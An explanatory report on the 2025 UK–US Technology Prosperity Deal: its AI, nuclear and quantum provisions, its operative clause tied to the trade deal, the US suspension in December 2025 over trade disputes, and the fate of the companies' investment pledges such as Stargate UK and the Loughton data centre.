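# The UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025 and Its Suspension

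## What the two governments signed in September 2025

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding between the United Kingdom and the United States on artificial intelligence (AI), civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed it on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit. It has no legal force and commits no money. US technology companies announced UK investments alongside it, which the British government put at £31 billion, but those pledges are not part of the memorandum. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the deal, citing slow progress on a separate UK–US trade deal. According to press reports, work partly resumed in February 2026.

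The trade deal needs explaining first, because one sentence in the memorandum ties the start of the technology deal to it.

### The trade deal of May 2025

The Economic Prosperity Deal, announced on 8 May 2025, is a framework on tariffs and market access. The two governments agreed a set of "General Terms" and then had to put them into effect measure by measure. The 10% tariff that Trump had placed on most imports stayed in force, according to EY's *US and UK unveil trade deal* (2025), so Britain obtained relief only for particular goods. The United States cut its tariff on British cars from 27.5% to 10% for the first 100,000 a year, which was nearly all of the previous year's exports according to Capital Brief's *Car, ethanol and steel tariff cuts as part of US-UK trade deal*. It also agreed to remove the tariff on certain British aerospace products.

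In return, Britain opened duty-free quotas for 13,000 tonnes of American beef a year and 1.4 billion litres of ethanol. British farmers got a tariff-free quota for the same amount of beef in the American market. American beef must still meet British food rules. According to Diss Express' *Key points of the UK-US trade deal explained*, Starmer insisted that the government had kept to its "red lines" on farming standards.

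The car quota, the aerospace tariff cut and the beef quota all took effect on 30 June 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Early reports in May said the US tariff on British steel would fall to zero, but the presidential order of June, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), only directed the Secretary of Commerce to set up quotas later. On the day of the Chequers signing, the US still charged a 25% tariff on British steel, compared with 50% for other countries, according to the employers' organisation CBI.

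The two governments had left pharmaceuticals, the remaining tariffs and an agreement on digital trade for later talks. Britain's Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from UK users, stayed as it was. The Department for Business and Trade told Parliament that the deal was a "first step".

The General Terms also mentioned continuing discussions towards a technology partnership. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2025), an analysis for the trade association BritishAmerican Business, treats the September memorandum as fulfilling that promise and as a pillar of the trade deal. The two documents were linked from the start, and by September the two governments had carried out about half of the General Terms.

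### The AI provisions

The text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, runs to four sections: purpose, areas of cooperation, operation and discontinuation, and a timeline. AI comes first among the areas of cooperation, with eight items:

1. Joint "flagship" research programmes in AI for science. The American side includes the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health; the British side includes the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the public research funder UKRI. Subjects include biotechnology, fusion, and precision medicine for cancer and for rare and chronic diseases. The programmes may involve joint funding and time on publicly supported computing in both countries.
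2. Automated laboratories and further shared computing, with an updated partnership between DSIT and the Department of Energy.
3. A partnership between NASA and the UK Space Agency on AI models for space, including models for lunar and Martian missions.
4. "Pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", and support for the adoption of American and British AI technology.
5. Promotion of AI exports from both countries across the "full stack" of chips, data centres and models.
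6. Exploration of joint work on secure AI infrastructure and on AI hardware.
7. Workforce development, so that citizens of both countries benefit from AI across the supply chain.
8. A closer partnership between the two governments' AI testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Much of this was already under way. The National Science Foundation and UKRI had agreed on joint research proposals in 2023, and Lentini and Adam asked what the new programmes would add. On the workforce, they found two separate sets of domestic schemes and no explanation of how cooperation would improve either. NASA and the UK Space Agency had also long worked together, but Lentini and Adam thought a formal commitment on AI was worth having there.

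The fourth item is the vaguest and potentially the most political. Neither government defined "pro-innovation" or committed to passing, repealing or refraining from any particular law. Lentini and Adam observe that the two countries had been moving in opposite directions, the United States from safety and oversight under Joe Biden towards lighter regulation under Trump, and Britain from Rishi Sunak's "pro-innovation" approach towards a more cautious one under Starmer. Some of their member companies feared that British AI policy might stifle innovation, and hoped it would differ from EU policy, especially where EU policy causes friction with the United States. "Pro-innovation" could mean the policy those companies wanted, but it could equally describe existing British policy.

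The deal's wording on exports is even-handed, but the American presentation was less so. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said that through the deal "the United States is exporting its world-class tech stack", which implies that Britain is a customer.

### The two institutes

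AISI, part of DSIT, tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. CAISI, its American counterpart in the Department of Commerce, evaluates models and works with companies on standards. In April 2024, when both were still called AI Safety Institutes, they signed their own memorandum on developing tests for advanced models. They have since carried out joint red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

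The Technology Prosperity Deal gives the two institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" and names three kinds of work: developing best practice in standards for AI models and in metrology (the science of measurement, here applied to what a model can do), improving understanding of what the most advanced models are capable of, and exchanging staff. The memorandum does not set a number of joint tests, impose a duty to share results, or give either institute a right of access to a company's models.

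The White House announcement described the partnership as strengthened and "refocused". The shift shows in the AI provisions, which never use the word "safety". It probably came from American policy more than from negotiation with London. Six weeks later the United States signed a memorandum with Japan that also provides for "refocusing" CAISI's partnership with the Japanese AI Safety Institute, in that case towards promoting AI innovation through a secure and trustworthy ecosystem. The practical stakes for the British institute were modest, because its work with CAISI predated the Technology Prosperity Deal, which expressly leaves existing agreements between the two governments unchanged.

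### Nuclear power, quantum and 6G

The memorandum's firmest numerical targets are in its nuclear section. The governments aim to complete reactor design reviews within two years and site licensing within one, and to be fully independent of Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. They also plan to share fusion research facilities and data. In quantum technology, they plan a joint taskforce on benchmarking (ways of comparing the performance of quantum hardware, software and algorithms), a "Quantum Code Challenge" for researchers and an exchange programme for industry. Shorter passages cover research security, precise timing for critical infrastructure, private investment, and research on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The US telecommunications agency NTIA (2025) and DSIT announced a separate memorandum on 6G the same day.

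### When it starts and how it ends

Section III of the memorandum sets out its legal character. The governments first declare that the technology deal builds on the trade deal. They then state that the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the trade deal. Documents of this kind usually take effect on signature, but this one takes effect when there has been enough progress in a separate negotiation.

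The governments did not define "substantive progress", name anyone to judge it or set a date for it. "Alongside" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the memorandum runs by itself once enough progress has been made, or that the technology work continues only while the trade work does. On the day of signing, a British official could have argued that there was already enough progress because cars, aerospace goods and beef were crossing the Atlantic on new terms, and an American official could have replied that the talks on digital trade were unfinished.

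The two governments may change the memorandum by mutual written decision. Either may end it by written notice, effective on a date both accept or, if they cannot agree on one, 180 days after the notice is delivered. The memorandum contains no procedure for suspending it.

The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, commits neither government to spend money, and requires cooperation to fit within each country's existing laws. Its wording is also tentative. The "Participants" (a treaty would use "Parties") "intend" to collaborate, and termination is "expected" to begin after 180 days. The memorandum lists UK independence from Russian fuel by 2028 as one of several areas in which both countries expect to work together, but the White House announcement described it as a UK commitment under the deal.

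A government that stops cooperating under such a text therefore breaks no legal obligation. The operative clause also gives it a stated reason for stopping, or for never having started.

The operative date also affects the timetable in Section IV. The governments planned to convene a working group of ministers within six months of the memorandum becoming operative, and to hold formal talks on progress within twelve months and annually after that. If the memorandum became operative on signature, the working group was due by 18 March 2026 and the first formal talks by 18 September 2026. If "substantive progress" came only on, say, 1 January 2026, the deadlines moved to 1 July 2026 and 1 January 2027. If it never came, neither deadline took effect. Lentini and Adam expected the ministers to meet by mid-March 2026 and the CBI expected them to meet by April, so both were counting roughly from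 the signature.

Neither government is known to have said publicly that the memorandum had become operative. For a time, officials acted as though it had. The heading of NTIA's 18 September announcement referred to the "implementation" of the deal. Lentini and Adam had heard that the two governments were exchanging implementation guides. They also describe a call for joint quantum research as part of the deal, with up to $500,000 for American researchers who work with British centres. Work on at least some projects therefore began without public confirmation of whether the condition for starting it had been met.

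### The same deal with other countries

The operative clause looks unusual beside those in the memoranda that the United States later signed under the same name with Japan, Sweden and Finland, none of which depends on a trade deal to take effect. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), dated 28 October 2025, "becomes operative when both Participants have signed". Sweden's, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America* (2026), took effect on the date of the last signature. So did Finland's of 29 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and Finland Set Technology Prosperity Deal With No Spending Pledge*. All three are non-binding, commit no money and set the same 180-day period for ending them.

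Sweden and Finland are weak comparisons because the European Union negotiates tariffs on their behalf, so neither could have delivered a trade deal by itself. Japan is a better comparison because it conducts its own trade policy. It had reached a tariff agreement with Washington in the summer of 2025, yet its technology memorandum has no such condition. South Korea signed a memorandum in the same month as Japan, and MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Seoul and Washington had agreed to launch a working group to carry it out. The United States evidently did not require every partner to accept the condition in the British text. The two governments have not explained why it is there. The British memorandum was the earliest of these, and American negotiators may have dropped the idea afterwards, or they may have wanted leverage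 over trade talks with London that they knew were incomplete.

### Early judgements

The day after the signing, Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* called the memorandum "relatively light on detail" and noted that neither government had undertaken to change its laws in specific ways, alter its trade rules or provide specific funding. The firm still saw a purpose in the document, because the priority areas are ones in which Western leadership seems under threat from China, and common standards and security rules could keep some Chinese companies out of both markets. It also asked who would control the infrastructure and models that Britain came to rely on, and whether somebody abroad might hold a "kill switch".

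Computer Weekly's opinion piece *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* went further, arguing that a memorandum of understanding is not a deal, because a deal is an exchange in which each side gets something of value, with payments, deadlines and deliverables written down. It objected that the memorandum involved no money and gave ministers more time to set up a working group than most technology companies need to ship a product. The column likened the result to vapourware, software that a company announces and never delivers. It also argued that the arrangement favours large American companies over small British ones, which risk becoming a source of talent for their competitors. The two complaints are slightly at odds, since a text with so little in it cannot by itself do much for anybody. The second makes more sense as a complaint about the company investments and about access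 to government, neither of which depended on the memorandum.

Lentini and Adam, by contrast, went through the text item by item and counted 27 commitments: eight on AI, eight on nuclear energy, seven on quantum technology and four on other subjects. The governments, however, said only that they "intend" to do these things. Lentini and Adam's organisation, which incorporates the American Chamber of Commerce in the UK, represents companies that stand to gain from closer ties. They still regretted that the deal lacked legal force, measurable targets and anything on cross-border data flows, and they wanted Britain to reconsider the Digital Services Tax. They valued the ministerial group, which had a date to meet, and the annual review, because these could turn broad intentions into projects and reveal which had stalled. The CBI also welcomed the deal's direction and was waiting to see it carried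 out.

The critics and supporters hardly differed on the text. They disagreed, reasonably in the autumn of 2025, about whether regular meetings between ministers could make up for the absence of obligations. Neither side discussed a weakness in the case for the meetings, which were themselves subject to the operative clause. The part of the deal that Lentini and Adam valued most would therefore begin only if the trade talks went well enough.

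## Why the United States paused the deal in December 2025

The United States stopped work on the Technology Prosperity Deal less than three months after signing it. Washington said it did so because Britain had made too little progress on the trade deal. Talks on that deal had stalled on steel, although they had just produced an agreement on medicines. Washington did not say publicly which British policies it objected to, but press reports, mostly based on unnamed officials, pointed to food standards, the Digital Services Tax and the Online Safety Act.

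### The sequence of events

On 26 November 2025, the day of the Budget, the British government published its *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) and kept the tax in place. The report restates the government's position that Britain will remove the tax once there is a global agreement on how to divide the right to tax large companies between countries.

Five days later, on 1 December, the two governments announced an agreement in principle on drug prices. Britain agreed to pay 25% more for new medicines and to reduce the rebates it collects from drug companies. In exchange, the United States agreed to exempt British medicines and medical technology from the tariffs it charges on national security grounds, according to *U.S. Government Announces Agreement in Principle with the United Kingdom* (2025), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). USTR presented this as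 a result of the May trade deal.

British officials told the Financial Times on Monday 15 December that the United States had suspended the deal "last week", according to Reuters' *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025). Peter Kyle, the business and trade secretary, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Washington the week of the suspension. They discussed tariffs on whisky and steel, and cooperation on critical minerals. Kyle's office said that he had stressed "keeping up momentum" and that talks would continue in January, according to Smout's Reuters report, *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). Neither government has said whether Kyle learned of the pause at those meetings.

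The New York Times' *U.S.-U.K. Trade Deal Hits Stumbling Block* (2025) first reported the suspension at the weekend, around 13 December. British officials confirmed it to other news organisations on 15 and 16 December, and some headlines described it as a halt to £31 billion of investment. On Tuesday 16 December Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, gave an American explanation on the record in a post on X. AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal* dates the suspension to that Tuesday. The British officials' earlier date is more likely to be right, because the New York Times had reported the suspension before Kratsios posted.

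On 17 December a British government spokesperson replied that London looked forward to resuming work "as quickly as possible", according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*. Ministers avoided the word "suspended". When an MP asked whether it applied, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan did not say yes or no. But in his answer of 27 January, published in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), he looked forward to "resuming work", in effect admitting that work had stopped.

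### Kratsios's wording and the memorandum's

Kratsios wrote that the United States hoped to resume work "once the UK has made substantial progress in implementing its commitments" under the trade deal. He described this as "in line with Section III" of the memorandum, according to ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. However, the operative clause in Section III refers to progress "being made" on the trade deal without specifying by which country. Both countries made promises in that deal, so under the memorandum an American delay counts against progress as much as a British one, but Kratsios's condition covers only British delays.

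This mattered because the United States had not yet carried out an undertaking of its own. In the White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025), it undertook to "promptly construct a quota" for British steel and aluminium at its ordinary tariff rates, on the understanding that Britain would meet American requirements on supply chains and the ownership of plants. By December the plan to remove the steel tariffs was on hold indefinitely, according to BBC News' *Negotiations over US-UK tech deal stall* (2025). Washington could have replied that Britain had to meet the requirements first. Under the memorandum's wording, that would have been a dispute about what each side owed the other, but Kratsios's wording left out what the United States owed.

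Britain had a case even on his narrower test. It had opened the beef quota in June. It had also promised in the General Terms to try to improve conditions for drug companies, and the agreement of 1 December made some improvement. But neither text defines how much progress is enough, so the United States could answer that Britain had done too little.

Kratsios also treated a condition for starting as a condition for continuing. The clause concerns when the memorandum "becomes operative", but he wrote of resuming work that had already begun. The ambiguous word "alongside" allows his reading, and British ministers did not challenge it in their public replies.

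The United States paused the deal without formally discontinuing it, which would have required written notice. Notice given on 16 December would have ended the memorandum 180 days later, on 14 June 2026, unless the two governments agreed on another date. Kratsios announced no notice and said he looked forward to "continuing our productive collaboration". A pause had practical advantages over an exit for Washington. It took effect at once, the United States could lift it without negotiating a new text, and Britain still had something to gain by making concessions. On 14 January, in another answer published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan still described the memorandum as "a political and policy-level understanding" between the two governments.

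### Food standards and other non-tariff barriers

A non-tariff barrier is a rule or standard, other than a tariff, that restricts imports. American officials objected to British food safety rules that keep out some American farm products. The most contentious of these products in Britain are chlorine-washed chicken and hormone-treated beef. The Financial Times reported that British rules on industrial goods also frustrated American officials.

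The White House had told Americans in June that Britain "will reduce or eliminate numerous non-tariff barriers". The General Terms from May commit Britain to much less. On farm trade, the two countries "plan to work constructively" to improve access, and they affirm that imported food must meet the importing country's health standards. On industrial goods, each country intends to treat the other's testing and certification bodies no less favourably than its own. They also intend to negotiate further agreements to recognise each other's product checks and to discuss which standards organisations follow international principles. Most of these are promises to talk, so Britain could keep its food rules without breaking the terms, although an American official who relied on the White House summary might well have expected more.

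Another complaint, reported in PYMNTS's *US Hits Pause on Implementing UK Trade Deal* (2025), was that Britain had not increased its imports of American farm products "as promised". The General Terms contain no such promise. Britain agreed to let in set quantities of beef and ethanol duty-free, but British importers decide how much to buy.

Britain refused to lower its food standards. The governing Labour Party had promised in its manifesto not to water down farming standards, and ministers maintained that the extra beef access did not compromise them. Britain's relations with the European Union gave it another reason to refuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations*, Britain and the EU have committed themselves to an agreement on food and plant health that would ease checks on trade between them. The more closely British rules follow European ones, the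 harder it becomes for Britain to admit American products that the EU keeps out.

### The Digital Services Tax

The Digital Services Tax falls on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces, whereas corporation tax falls on profit. According to HMRC's *Digital Services Tax Manual*, a corporate group pays only if its worldwide revenue from these services exceeds £500 million in a year and more than £25 million of that comes from UK users. It then pays 2% of the UK revenue above £25 million.

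A search company with £1 billion of revenue from UK users would pass both thresholds. It would subtract £25 million and pay 2% of the remaining £975 million, which is £19.5 million. It would owe the same amount whether it made £50 million or £400 million of profit on that revenue.

Under the UK government's *Work out your Digital Services Tax*, a group with a low profit margin may choose to pay 0.8 times its operating margin times its revenue after the allowance. If the search company's margin were 1%, it would owe 0.8 × 0.01 × £975 million, or £7.8 million. The two methods give the same answer at a margin of 2.5%, so companies with higher margins have no reason to use the alternative. Marketplaces get some relief on sales that involve a user in another country with a similar tax.

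These rules apply regardless of a company's nationality, but American companies pay most of the tax because of the services it covers and its high worldwide threshold. Receipts rose from £380 million in the financial year 2021–22 to £808 million in 2024–25, according to the government's review.

American critics wanted Britain to abolish its digital services tax. Republicans in the House of Representatives, led by Ron Estes, wrote to Trump about the tax around the time of his September visit, according to Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes. After the pause, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), which represents technology companies, complained that Britain had reviewed the tax without showing any intention of repealing it. Canada had set a precedent in June 2025, when it announced that it would rescind its own digital services tax and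 Trump agreed to resume trade negotiations, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025).

Britain had made no comparable promise. The General Terms do not mention the tax. They commit both countries to negotiate "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions". An American negotiator could try to read that phrase broadly enough to include the tax, but agreeing to negotiate does not commit Britain to cutting it.

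Ministers said that they would not negotiate the tax away, but their position had been more flexible in private. During the spring trade talks, officials drew up proposals to reduce what American companies paid by spreading the tax over more companies while raising the same total. *US puts £31bn tech 'prosperity deal' with Britain on ice* (2025), the Guardian's report on the pause as reprinted by Sylhet Mirror, cites the Guardian's earlier story about these proposals. The government had not adopted the proposals by December.

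### The Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal and harmful content. On 17 March 2025, Ofcom, the communications regulator, gained the power to enforce the duties on illegal content, according to TechInformed. The trade talks therefore coincided with the first months of enforcement against companies, many of them American.

It is less clear what the United States wanted on online safety than on food or tax. The New York Times listed the online safety rules among the causes of American frustration, but December press reports did not identify any amendment or exemption that Washington had requested. Matthew Sinclair, head of CCIA's London office, complained of regulators "wielding unprecedented powers" without adequate protection for companies. He did not name the Online Safety Act, and his complaint could also apply to other British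 regulators.

The General Terms do not mention online safety either. During the talks, British officials had promised to review how online safety rules were enforced, according to Sylhet Mirror, but ministers refused to bargain over the rules themselves. A review of enforcement would leave the law unchanged, so the promise could easily have disappointed American negotiators who hoped to change it.

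### Competing explanations

Officials in both governments publicly linked the technology deal to the trade deal. Kratsios did so on 16 December. Lord Vallance, the British science minister, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 17 March 2026 that building scientific relations with the United States was "not straightforward" because it was "tied up with a trade deal" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Neither said which dispute had caused the trouble. Two named outsiders gave similar accounts. Sinclair blamed a lack of progress on "broader trade issues". Allie Renison, a former government trade adviser, told the BBC that the two countries had a "slightly piecemeal approach", linking separate areas to one another, and that the pause was probably "a bit of posturing".

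The more specific explanations come from unnamed sources. The New York Times relied on two people familiar with the decision. Its report covered food safety but, according to PYMNTS, singled out the tax and the online safety rules as particular frustrations. The Guardian quoted a British government source who called the pause "the usual bit of hardball negotiations by the Americans" and said the drug agreement had also been on and off before the two sides settled it.

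City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* linked the pause to the Budget. The evidence is mainly that the pause followed the Budget, and the timing does not fit especially well. The Budget left the digital tax unchanged, and the United States announced the drug agreement five days later. If the tax decision angered Washington, it did not stop American negotiators from making a deal where Britain was willing to pay for one.

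The technology talks were separate from the trade talks, so the two governments could leave the tax and online safety out of the memorandum and still argue about them in the trade talks. RTÉ's *UK and US agree £31 billion tech pact to mark Trump's visit* reported in September that online safety laws and digital taxes "were not part of the discussions over the pact". The Department for Business and Trade's *UK-US Trade* (2025), a ministerial statement of 13 October, lists "digital and technology, tariff and non-tariff barriers" among the subjects of the trade talks in August and September. The operative clause made the memorandum depend on those trade talks.

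An unnamed British official quoted by City AM also described "hardball negotiating" and said Washington was pressing London on food standards, industrial regulation and digital taxes in parallel talks. British officials had an interest in presenting the pause as routine bargaining, but the official's list overlaps with the New York Times's account on food and tax.

The United States most likely held back technology cooperation to gain leverage across the trade talks as a whole. It is unclear which grievance mattered most. Kratsios's phrase "its commitments" best fits the dispute over non-tariff barriers, which Britain had agreed in May to work on. Britain had made no commitment on the Digital Services Tax or the Online Safety Act, unless Washington counted the promise to negotiate on digital trade as one.

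## What became of the companies' investment pledges

The companies' pledges were not part of the memorandum, so the American pause did not cancel them, but two of the most prominent projects stalled. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a plan to run its models on computers in Britain, citing energy costs and regulation. In October Microsoft pulled out of a planned supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, where the developer had learned that it would get no grid power until the 2030s. The government does not audit the pledges, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining money the companies have spent.

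### What the companies announced

The table starts from the list in the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, published on 16 September 2025, two days before the signing. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that most AI models run on.

| Company | Sum | Purpose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $30bn (£22bn), 2025–2028 | Data centres and running costs, including a supercomputer of more than 23,000 GPUs at Loughton | Left Loughton in October 2026; says the decision concerns one site |
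| Google | £5bn over two years | Data centre at Waltham Cross, research and engineering | Opening of the data centre announced in September 2025 |
| CoreWeave | £1.5bn | Data centre capacity, partly with DataVita in Scotland | Planned as of September 2025 |
| Salesforce | $2bn (£1.4bn) to 2030 | UK business and AI research teams | Announced September 2025 |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1bn | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire | Announced September 2025 |
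| BlackRock | £500m | Data centres, including one west of London | Announced September 2025 |
| Scale AI | £39m over two years | Larger London headquarters | Announced September 2025 |
| Nvidia | None given | 120,000 GPUs deployed with partners; money for start-ups | A small project with BT and Nscale was going ahead in July 2026 |
| Nscale | None in the list | Up to 60,000 GPUs, for Loughton and Stargate UK | Loughton has no grid power until the 2030s |
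| OpenAI | None given | Stargate UK, with up to 8,000 GPUs at first | Paused April 2026 |
| Blackstone | £10bn, outside the £31bn | Data centre campus in the North East AI Growth Zone | Site designated September 2025 |

Without Blackstone's £10 billion, the listed sums total about £31.4 billion, and Microsoft accounts for 70% of that. Only half of Microsoft's $30 billion is capital spending. Microsoft says the other half supports its existing operations in Britain, including 6,000 employees. So about £11 billion, more than a third of the £31 billion, is running costs, much of which Microsoft would presumably have paid without a state visit. The government credited the whole £31 billion to American firms, but AI Pathfinder is British. Without it, the listed sums total about £30.4 billion.

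Nvidia pledged 120,000 GPUs, half of them through Nscale, a British company that builds and rents out AI data centres. Loughton needed about 23,000 GPUs and Stargate UK could have grown to 31,000, so these two projects, which later stalled, could have taken most of Nscale's 60,000.

The government designated the North East AI Growth Zone for data centres, with the "potential" for more than 5,000 jobs. The zone was to contain Blackstone's campus in Northumberland and the first Stargate UK site, Cobalt Park near Newcastle.

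Several of the sums ministers mentioned in September had been pledged earlier. The government listed Amazon's £8 billion and Oracle's $5 billion separately, as earlier commitments. CoreWeave's £1.5 billion came on top of £1 billion from the previous year, and Salesforce was extending a $4 billion programme from 2023. Powell (2025) reported in the China Daily article *UK secures record US investment* that Blackstone had already committed its £10 billion.

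### Why the totals differ

The £31 billion covers technology only. *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments* (Nolan, 2025) gives roughly the same total in dollars.

The £150 billion covers American investment in Britain across all sectors. It includes £100 billion from Blackstone over ten years and £3.9 billion from the property company Prologis, according to the UK government's *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit*. It also includes the Microsoft and Google pledges, according to Powell, so adding it to the £31 billion would count at least £27 billion twice.

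The White House's $350 billion total includes money moving in both directions. In its fact sheet on the state visit, the White House described the sum as "new commercial outcomes" for the two countries. It included more than $80 billion that the British government would spend with American technology and defence companies over five years, $30 billion that the drug company GSK would invest in the United States, and more than $5 billion that BP would put into energy production, mostly in the Gulf of Mexico. At least $115 billion was therefore British money going to America. If the £150 billion (about $205 billion) makes up the American side, the British side is $145 billion, which is roughly consistent with those three items.

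The £250 billion figure is probably the $350 billion two-way total converted to pounds, which comes to about £257 billion at the exchange rate the government used for Microsoft's pledge.

The White House presented the $350 billion as part of the Technology Prosperity Deal, but the memorandum commits neither government to spend anything. An $80 billion British purchasing programme also differs in kind from a data centre that an American company pays for. Of the four totals, only the £31 billion reasonably measures what technology companies offered Britain that week, though it is still on the high side.

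### The Guardian's investigation

In March 2026 the Guardian's Aisha Down visited the Loughton site, where Nscale had said a supercomputer would be operating by the end of the year. Down found a working scaffolding yard and no evidence of construction, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). Nscale had announced in September 2025 that it had "confirmed" its UK investment by buying the site, which suggests that the investment plan was older than the deal. Land records still named another company as the owner, but this is weaker evidence than the scaffolding yard because registration in England can lag a sale by months.

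The Guardian also found that the government had issued a press release about a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale, although nobody had signed one. DSIT replied that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Nor had the government actively audited the £14 billion in private commitments cited in its AI plan of January 2025, a figure based on companies' own reports. The Guardian called the results "phantom investments". The phrase fits the unsigned contract better than Loughton, where Nscale had a project but was far behind its published schedule.

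Even the money that companies spend may do less for the British economy than the headline suggests. Servers and chips last for years, so a company that buys them records capital investment, as it would for a building. But Nvidia's chips are imported, so in the national accounts the purchase raises investment and imports by the same amount and by itself adds nothing to British output. The benefit has to come later, from operating the machines and from what customers do with them.

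Chips can be a large part of a data centre's cost. Clinton Hasell of Kao Data, a British data centre developer, told the Commons Business and Trade Committee in April 2026 that a 36-megawatt data centre costs £500 million without computers. At that rate, the planned 50-megawatt first stage at Loughton would cost about £700 million before equipment. Nscale had pledged £2 billion for Loughton, so equipment may well have made up most of the pledge, although some of the money could have been for the later expansion to 90 megawatts. The government did not say how CoreWeave's £1.5 billion divides between buildings and chips.

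### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and Nscale as a source of "sovereign" computing, meaning that its models would run on machines in Britain for public services, finance, research and national security. The government called it a "major deal", but OpenAI did not commit to buying any computing power. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), the company wrote that it "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, meaning that it would consider buying their computing power, with the "potential" to reach 31,000 GPUs over time. It gave no minimum purchase or sum of money.

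On 9 April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Cobalt Park had about 35 megawatts of existing data centre capacity, but nobody had applied for planning permission or started building more, as Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reported. In July, the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement.

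The complaint about energy was well founded. Matthew Evans of the trade association techUK gave the Business and Trade Committee estimates from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, for the yearly energy cost of a 100-megawatt data centre: £220 million in Britain, £156 million in France, £67 million in Sweden and £55 million in the United States. But high prices do not explain why OpenAI changed its mind within seven months, because British electricity was already expensive when it made its announcement. Evans said that business leaders had ranked energy among the top two barriers to investment for four years running.

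The regulatory complaint was mainly about copyright. The government had planned to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work without permission, but after a backlash from musicians and other artists, it adopted a holding position without that exemption in late March 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" to cite regulation when Europe had similar copyright problems. The complaint also fitted Stargate UK poorly, because OpenAI had described the project as a place to run models, and the dispute was mostly about training them. Hasell told MPs that British copyright law did not restrict services that only run models trained elsewhere. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice president, disagreed, arguing that a model that cannot lawfully read and analyse text is less useful to customers even after training. His argument gives OpenAI's complaint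 about regulation some basis, though a weaker one than its complaint about energy has.

Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, thought the stated reasons "real enough" but incomplete. He also pointed to rising infrastructure costs, fragile chip supplies and doubts about how soon AI would become profitable. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bloomberg described it as reining in its spending plans before the listing. These pressures explain the timing better than British policy does, and the pledge's loose wording made Stargate UK easy to put off.

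### Loughton and Microsoft's $30 billion

Microsoft's commitment to Loughton was firmer. It had agreed to lease computing capacity there from Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* reported that, as late as March 2026, Nscale expected the site to open in the last quarter of the year.

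By July it was clear that the grid connection would not be ready in time for the site's planned opening. For a while Nscale looked for other sources of electricity and aimed for 2027, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* that by early October the expected delay had grown to years. On 18 October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had left the project. The newspaper gave no reason, according to Dina (2026) in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*. Microsoft confirmed the exit the next day, saying that the decision "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it still intended to build.

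Microsoft has not withdrawn its $30 billion pledge. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that Microsoft had earmarked part of the money for the Loughton supercomputer. Microsoft's statement left open whether it would spend that part elsewhere in Britain. Other sites face similar delays. Milward told MPs in April that Microsoft was planning capacity in the north of England that it could not switch on until 2033, even if it finished building within 18 months. The pledge runs to the end of 2028, so Microsoft could spend all the money and still own British data centres that have no power.

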